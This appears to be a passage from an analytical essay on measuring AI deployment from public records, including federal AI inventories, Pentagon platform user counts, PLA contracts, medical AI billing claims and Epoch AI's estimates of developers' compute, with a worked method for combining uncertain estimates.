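US law requires federal agencies to list their AI "use cases", meaning applications of AI to particular tasks. The 2025 inventory has 3,611, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives an increase of nearly 70%, which is consistent with the larger 2024 total of 2,133 cited in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*.

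Even 70% overstates the growth in AI use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting, not its use of AI. Leaving NASA out of both years reduces the increase to about 51%. NASA had listed 390 uses for the 2022 fiscal year, before new guidance on research projects cut its total, so its count has fallen and risen largely because of changes in what it had to report.

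The total of 3,611 federal AI uses also includes plans, pilots and retired systems. About half (1,818) were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Among uses for which agencies gave a stage, Brookings found that nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage.

The number of entries also doesn't show how many people use AI. A chatbot for 10,000 employees and a model that sorts images for a single laboratory can each take up one line. Eric Ueland, a senior budget official, said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. That group has 24 agencies, so at least 190,000 people had access. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes estimated licence counts, which are more useful than a count of entries, though some licences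 may be unused.

Entries can also go out of date quickly. Government Executive counted 25 uses of Claude in the 2025 inventory, but noted that the Trump administration had since ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software.

### Missing and mistaken entries

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has found that the inventories wrongly include some items and omit others. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 1,241 uses that 20 agencies had reported for the 2022 fiscal year. Only 228 were in production, and 346 entries gave no stage of development. Fifteen of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors. The Department of Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development. Agencies had wrongly included 277 research projects, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they weren't AI.

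GAO told the 15 agencies to correct their inventories. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later GAO audit, found the recommendations to nine of them still open. Generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110. But 159 of the 282 were still being planned, bought or developed. The other 123 included systems under test and some that agencies had retired, so fewer than 123 were in operation. GAO again found duplicates and empty fields, and considered the data reliable enough only for a general overview.

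GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best measure of what a public inventory leaves out, because it compared the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) public list of AI uses with its internal one. In December 2024 the public list had 49 uses and the internal list had 107, a ratio of 0.46. Much of the gap is legitimate, since agencies may withhold sensitive uses, some research and common commercial products.

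The IRS's internal list was incomplete too. It left out AI tools that contractors supplied to the agency's criminal investigators. Some entries combined tools or applications that GAO thought should be separate, which also lowers the count. The IRS had started 43 other uses before August 2022 but didn't add them to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. Its first public list, in August 2022, had 10 entries, and by June 2025 the internal inventory had 126. Part of that growth came from finding old projects.

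The Small Business Administration published its first AI inventory only in March 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on small-business contracting. The agency had paused all its AI use a year earlier, and by April 2026 it had made exceptions for only seven pilot or pre-pilot projects.

### Counting users at the Pentagon

The civilian inventory excludes the Pentagon, so GenAI.mil doesn't appear in it. According to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), that total covers everyone who used the platform that week. The same week, Harper (2026) reported about half a million heavy users in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Both figures come from Pentagon officials, and outsiders can't check them against the platform's logs.

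In June, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users, though the headline says only "users". The figure was more likely a count of everyone who had used the platform. With 1.5 million daily users in June, one would expect far more than half a million power users in September.

Access figures are weaker evidence of AI deployment than purchasing records or inventories. OpenAI says that more than a million American government employees have access to ChatGPT, and that an expanded partnership makes about 23 million public-sector workers eligible for its tools. These workers are at most authorised to use the tools, and the figures don't show how many do.

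### Chinese military contracts

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes some of its tenders and awards. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), introduced a way of using these records to study what the military was buying and from whom. The researchers gathered award notices from PLA units and state-owned defence companies and selected those related to AI.

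The sample had 343 contracts from April to November 2020, according to CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, which makes the notices public so others can check them. The study estimated that the PLA was spending roughly as much on AI as the US military. It also found that PLA units were working on autonomous vehicles and surveillance systems for underwater use.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) used a much larger sample of 2,857 notices published between January 2023 and December 2024, or about 119 a month, compared with 43 in the earlier study. The number of notices also depends on which websites the researchers could reach and how they searched them, so the difference does not show that purchases nearly tripled.

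The newer study found that established defence companies still led, but private firms and research institutions also played a substantial part. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* reports that 1,560 organisations won at least one contract and 338 won more than one. Newer suppliers outside the traditional defence sector won 764 contracts, about 27% of the notices. Their true share may be higher, because the detailed analysis focused on repeat winners and left out the 1,222 organisations that won only once.

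Searches like these depend on how officials describe a purchase. They can miss a drone whose notice doesn't mention its AI software, and pick up ordinary software that a buyer calls intelligent. They also miss secret contracts, which probably cover the most sensitive weapons. The published notices are therefore better for finding suppliers and areas of interest than for estimating the size of the PLA's AI programme. Even a complete set of awards wouldn't show which systems arrived or worked.

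Requests for proposals are a step further from use than award notices. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of PLA requests from the same two years. The requests covered tools to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data. Matching them to the award notices could show how often a request led to a contract.

### The Xinjiang data centres

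Civilian tenders can reveal plans that a company would not announce abroad. Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* (2025) drew on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings for about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reported that the companies' investment plans named Nvidia's H100 and H200, whose export to China the US was then restricting. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reported that about 80,500 of the 115,000 chips were for a single site.

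There was much less evidence that the plans were being carried out. By June 2025 at least seven projects were under construction or had won tenders to supply AI computing, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. This suggests that some of the plans were serious, but it doesn't show that any chips had arrived. US officials doubted that China could obtain so many chips. Nvidia said that smuggled chips were unsuitable for large data centres, though it has an interest in playing down smuggling.

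The quantity alone is reason for caution, because it is about four-fifths of CNAS's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in 2024. At the $22,000–30,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes for legal sales, the chips would cost $2.5–3.5 billion, and smuggled ones would probably cost more. One investor planned to spend about 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million) over two years. Even if the investor spent all of that on chips at the lowest legal price, it could buy only about 32,000.

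A company can name a chip in an application long before it has found a seller. The 115,000 is therefore best treated as the number of chips the companies wanted, and adding it to an estimate of China's existing chips would be a mistake.

### Authorised medical devices and insurance claims

In medicine, researchers can compare a list of authorised AI products with records of their use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices by April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (Pajerowski, 2026). When a doctor uses one, the insurance claim may include a billing code specific to that kind of AI.

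*Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), the first study of its kind, searched 11 billion claims for AI billing codes. The FDA had by then authorised more than 500 devices, but the study found only 16 billable AI procedures, and a few of them made up most of the claims, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Rapid growth of medical artificial intelligence technology usage*. Only the tools for coronary artery disease and diabetic eye disease had passed 10,000 claims.

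A newer study examined radiologists' claims from 2018 to 2023 to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. According to AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*, the study found 23 AI services that Medicare had approved for payment at some point, compared with more than 1,200 authorised devices. Medicare paid only about a third of the claims. Radiologists may well have used the software for the unpaid claims too, so counting only paid claims could understate use by a factor of three.

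The number of authorised devices is almost no guide to how often doctors use them. Insurance claims give only a minimum for use. Many devices have no billing code, and one code can cover several competing products. A hospital that pays a yearly subscription for software that moves urgent scans to the top of the queue might use it on every patient without ever sending an insurer a separate claim.

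## Combining several records into one estimate

Several imperfect records can give a better estimate than any one of them, but only if they describe the same thing and don't all contain the same mistake. The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the stage of deployment and the date.
2. Convert every record to one unit.
3. Mark each record as a floor, a ceiling or a central estimate.
4. Remove records that repeat another record's source.
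5. Combine the central estimates, and use the floors and ceilings to rule out values.
6. State a range as well as a single figure.

The first step prevents the worst errors, since an average of installed and active capacity is not an estimate of either.

### The formula

One way to combine central estimates is to take a weighted average of their logarithms:

ln(combined estimate) = Σ(ln xᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σ(1 / σᵢ²)

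combined σ = 1 / √Σ(1 / σᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the i-th estimate and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its error on the logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving are errors of equal size. Each estimate's weight is 1/σᵢ², so an estimate with half the σ of another gets four times the weight.

Analysts rarely publish σ, but readers can often work it out. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, so σ = ln(1.4) / 1.28 ≈ 0.26.

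Suppose a satellite image suggests that a data centre has 200 MW of IT power (σ = 0.26), and a supplier's chip count suggests 260 MW (σ = 0.13). Both estimates are invented. The chip count gets four times the weight, so the combined logarithm is (ln 200 + 4 × ln 260) / 5 = 5.508, which corresponds to 247 MW. The combined σ is 0.116, giving an 80% range of 213 to 286 MW. If the owner's accounts showed that at least 230 MW was running, that would rule out the part of the range below 230 MW.

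This range is too narrow if the two estimates share an error. Perhaps the analyst worked out the power of one building from the image and from the chip count, then multiplied both by the same guess at how many buildings were in service. The formula for σ then needs another term:

σ² = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2ρw₁w₂σ₁σ₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ are 0.2 and 0.8 here, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If ρ is 0.5, σ rises to 0.138 and the range widens to 207–294 MW. The chip count alone had a σ of 0.13, so averaging in the image makes the estimate slightly less precise.

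### How much computing OpenAI uses

In 2026 Epoch AI used similar reasoning to estimate how much computing capacity each of the largest AI developers had in use at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts chips as in use if they are running and available to the developer, even if some are idle.

OpenAI is the easiest case because it disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses. That capacity tripled from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW during 2024, then reached 1.9 GW by the close of 2025.

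The first problem is whether OpenAI's 1.9 GW refers to IT power or total facility power. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% chance and facility power a 10% chance, in which case the figure must be divided by 1.1 to 1.7 to get IT power. After small allowances for rounding and reporting errors, Epoch AI's median estimate of IT power is 1.95 GW.

Epoch AI then estimates which chips used that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold, after a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. Assuming a longer lag lowers the estimated share of the newest chips.

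The last step converts power into H100-equivalents. With its share of the server and other IT equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A Blackwell chip needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s. One megawatt can therefore supply about 690 H100-equivalents of the older chip or 1,210 of the newer. Epoch AI's mix, which also includes some less efficient chips, works out at about 890:

1,950 MW × 890 H100-equivalents per MW ≈ 1.74 million H100-equivalents

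In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI combines the uncertainties with a program that draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of the results for OpenAI runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimated the rate of spending at the end of the year and divided that by the hourly price of an H100-equivalent. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The same check for the end of 2024 gave 506,000, compared with 384,000 from the power-based estimate, so the closer match for the end of 2025 may be partly luck.

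Epoch AI kept the power estimate because it needed fewer assumptions. Averaging the power and spending estimates with the formula above would give 1.70 million, with a 90% range of 1.36 to 2.13 million. But the two aren't independent, because Epoch AI chose to read the 1.9 GW as IT power partly because that reading agreed better with the spending estimate. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the range would be 1.30 to 2.24 million, about as wide as the range from power alone.

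### The other developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers. The last column shows each median divided by the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide, a total that assumes chips start running one quarter after they are sold.

| Developer, end of 2025 | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
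| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the world total. With a two-quarter lag, the world total would be 12 million and the medians would be just over half of it. But the longer lag would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which Epoch AI bases on chips their parent companies bought. With those reductions, the five developers' share is about 47%. Epoch AI's conclusion that they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity therefore holds with either lag, though only narrowly with the longer one.

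The figure for Anthropic starts from OpenAI's claim, in a memo to its investors, that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (taekim) reports that OpenAI was promoting its own lead in computing, so OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also gives 1.4 GW for 2025. That number may come from the same memo, so it shouldn't count as a second estimate unless it proves to have a different source.

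Other evidence about Anthropic conflicts. Its reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, which would suggest only about 730,000 H100-equivalents if both paid the same price. But two Amazon data centres built mainly or wholly for Anthropic held 500,000 to 700,000, and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere. Epoch AI suggests Anthropic may have paid less per chip or added much of its capacity late in the year.

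### Who gets the credit for rented and shared chips

Cloud companies also run developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI counts this computing for Anthropic, which pays for it and records all the revenue, but probably not for OpenAI, whose models Microsoft ran at its own expense. Including Microsoft's share could raise OpenAI's total by as much as about 25%, to 2.2 million. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in the table may therefore be too small.

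For DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how the parent company divides its chips. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning capacity served its cloud business in 2025. That half includes chips rented to outsiders such as Anthropic, as well as chips that run Gemini, DeepMind's model, for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall. It assumes that errors in the two guesses have a correlation of 0.5, so if one is too high, the other probably is too. This makes the uncertainty in DeepMind's overall share about a fifth larger than if the two guesses were independent.

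Meta also rents chips, and a supplier's accounts help put an upper limit on how many. Meta's contract with CoreWeave averages about $2.3 billion a year. But in the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had revenue of about $2 billion, and no customer outside its top two, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for more than 10% of that. Meta was therefore paying at a rate of at most about $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's average.

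Rental agreements can change how much computing capacity each company has available, even when no chips move. By mid-2026 SpaceX's two Memphis data centres had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but Anthropic was renting about 280,000 of them at Colossus 1, which left at most 1.1 million for SpaceXAI.

### What later disclosures imply

Nobody has published an audited count of the chips that OpenAI or Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, so the estimates can't be checked directly. Anthropic's later spending gives a rough check. It reportedly spent about $3 billion on computing in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of $12 billion a year. At the $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent-hour that companies typically paid on long contracts in August 2025, this would rent 860,000 to 1.05 million H100-equivalents. That is below Epoch AI's median of 1.19 million but within its range. The first-quarter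 spending also supports the idea that Anthropic's capacity grew late in 2025, which would explain why its spending for the whole year looked low.

The same press reports forecast that Anthropic would spend about $6 billion in the second quarter. The S-1 put actual spending at $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), so the forecast was about 7% too high.

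Third-quarter spending is harder to convert. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the total at nearly $10 billion, about half of it for more expensive short-notice computing. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent-hour. If Anthropic paid that price for its short-notice computing and $1.45 for the rest, it was renting about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. If it paid $1.30 for everything, the figure would be 3.5 million.

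### Which records come before service and which come after

A forecaster needs to know how early or late each record tends to appear:

| Record | Timing relative to service |
|---|---|
| Debt for Anthropic's new data centres | Before construction begins |
| Finished roof on a data centre | About 150 days before, by Epoch AI's default |
| Chip sales | About six weeks to six months before |
| Texas vehicle list | From several weeks before to a month after |
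| Waymo's recall filings | Two weeks to more than four months after the date of the count |
| Anthropic's quarterly accounts for 2026 | One to seven months after the quarter |

Debt is among the earliest signs of deployment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that lenders had provided about $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power, all intended for Anthropic, before construction started. A separate loan of up to $34.5 billion pays for Google's chips in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the amount paid out so far would be much better evidence of installed equipment than the amount promised.

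Companies also sign leases before the capacity is in use. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some contracts may never lead to any capacity. Patience notes that Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion with Nscale depends on financing that has not yet been secured.

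### Discounting an announcement

A forecaster can discount an announcement by the rate at which similar plans succeeded in the past. With few past cases, a simple correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Tesla advertised for vehicle operators in eight places, and five of them had a service within 15 months, so the formula gives 6/10, or 60%. But applying it separately by state gives 86% for Texas and Florida and 20% elsewhere, so 60% would be a poor forecast for either group. The 13% completion rate for power stations may likewise be a poor forecast for data centres.

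An average discount also works better for many projects than for one. If 60% of data centres open on time, a hundred projects of 1 GW each should provide about 60 GW by their planned dates, but a single project will provide either 1 GW or nothing by its date unless it opens in stages.

Delays matter more when capacity is growing quickly:

capacity on the planned date = planned capacity / growth per year^(delay in years)

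OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, a developer running three months late has 76% (1/3^0.25) of the capacity it planned for a given date.

For Anthropic, discounting the riskiest contracts barely changes an estimate for the next year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on suppliers' financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated. Only $4.3 billion of that was due by September 2027. The SpaceX contracts, at about $3.1 billion a month, matter more because either side could end both by the end of May 2027.

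EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic may spend less than that if suppliers deliver late, or more if it again buys extra computing at short notice.

### Forecasts that records can settle

Forecasters should specify which record will be used to check their forecast. Anthropic's share sale resolved FutureSearch's question about when the sale would happen, and the company's accounts resolved the question about second-quarter spending. The Texas list, however, can't be used to check EVXL's prediction about active Teslas.

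AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, predicted that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. It is too early to judge the forecast, but Epoch AI's sales data can show whether it is on course. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, companies will have sold about 135 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Assuming chips start running one quarter after they are sold, just under 110 million will be running by then, so the forecast looks slightly low.

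AI 2027 also predicted that the two or three largest developers would have a 15–20% share of the world's AI computing. If that means 15–20% each, OpenAI is on course too. Its capacity quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and two more years at those rates would take its share from 11% to about 19%.

### When a developer knows that people are watching

A record can become less reliable once investors or forecasters start to rely on it. Tesla could make its Texas fleet look larger by registering Cybercabs months before it needs them, though nothing shows that it has done so. Developers can seem ahead in computing by quoting total facility power instead of IT power, or by including buildings that are not yet running. They can also hide an expansion by spreading it over small sites or renting through other companies.

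A forecaster can guard against this by following two records that a company would have to manipulate separately, such as listed cars and mileage, or chillers and electricity use. If a company's listed fleet doubles but its mileage hasn't risen two months later, the list is probably no longer a good guide to the size of its service.
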